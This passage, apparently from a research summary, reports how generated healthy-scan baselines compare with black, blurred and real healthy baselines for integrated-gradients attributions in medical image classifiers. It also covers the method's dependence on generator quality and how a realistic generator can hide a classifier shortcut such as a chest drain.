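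The largest improvement over the black baseline was in manometry, where the share of attribution outside the diseased area fell by about 15%, from 0.85 to 0.72, which is still almost three-quarters. On the chest X-rays, a simple blur did about as well as the generated scans.

Ordinary healthy scans helped little as baselines for manometry and chest X-rays, and on the brain scans they did worse than a black image. Another person's scan differs from the patient's almost everywhere, so normal differences in anatomy can receive attributions too. The black image did relatively well on the brain scans, perhaps because the tumours were mostly bright.

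The measure somewhat favours the generated baselines, because pixels that match the baseline get no attribution. The generators changed pixels inside the mask 1.7 to 5.4 times as much, on average, as pixels outside it, which pushes the attributions towards the mask. This explains only part of the result, because subtracting the generated scan from the original put 87% to 97% of the total difference outside the mask. Integrated gradients removed many changes that didn't affect the classifier.

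Ablation tests were inconclusive. Their results varied with the filler, and a map restricted to the diseased area should have done well but often didn't. Geiger and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filler had created strange images or the classifier was using something outside that area.

### Dependence on the generator

The main objection to this approach is that the explanation depends on a second model, which may be wrong about what a healthy scan looks like. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this and report that their generators performed worst on chest X-rays. They used the classifier's internal activations to measure the distance between sets of scans. Diseased X-rays were 414 away from real healthy ones, and the generated "healthy" X-rays were still 348 or 388 away, depending on the generator. On the brain scans, the better generator reduced the distance from 1,240 to 291.

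To test how much the quality of the generated scan matters, the researchers added artificial tumours to healthy brain scans, so they knew exactly what the healthy version looked like. The attributions matched the tumour area less well the more the baseline differed from that version. Adding noise to the generated scans had a similar effect on all three kinds of real data.

A realistic generator can also hide a fault in the classifier. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and a classifier might learn to look for the drain instead of the air. If the generator repairs the lung but leaves the drain in place, the drain gets no attribution and the map highlights the lung. A black baseline might expose the shortcut. It therefore helps to view the generated baseline beside the original scan to see what the generator left unchanged.
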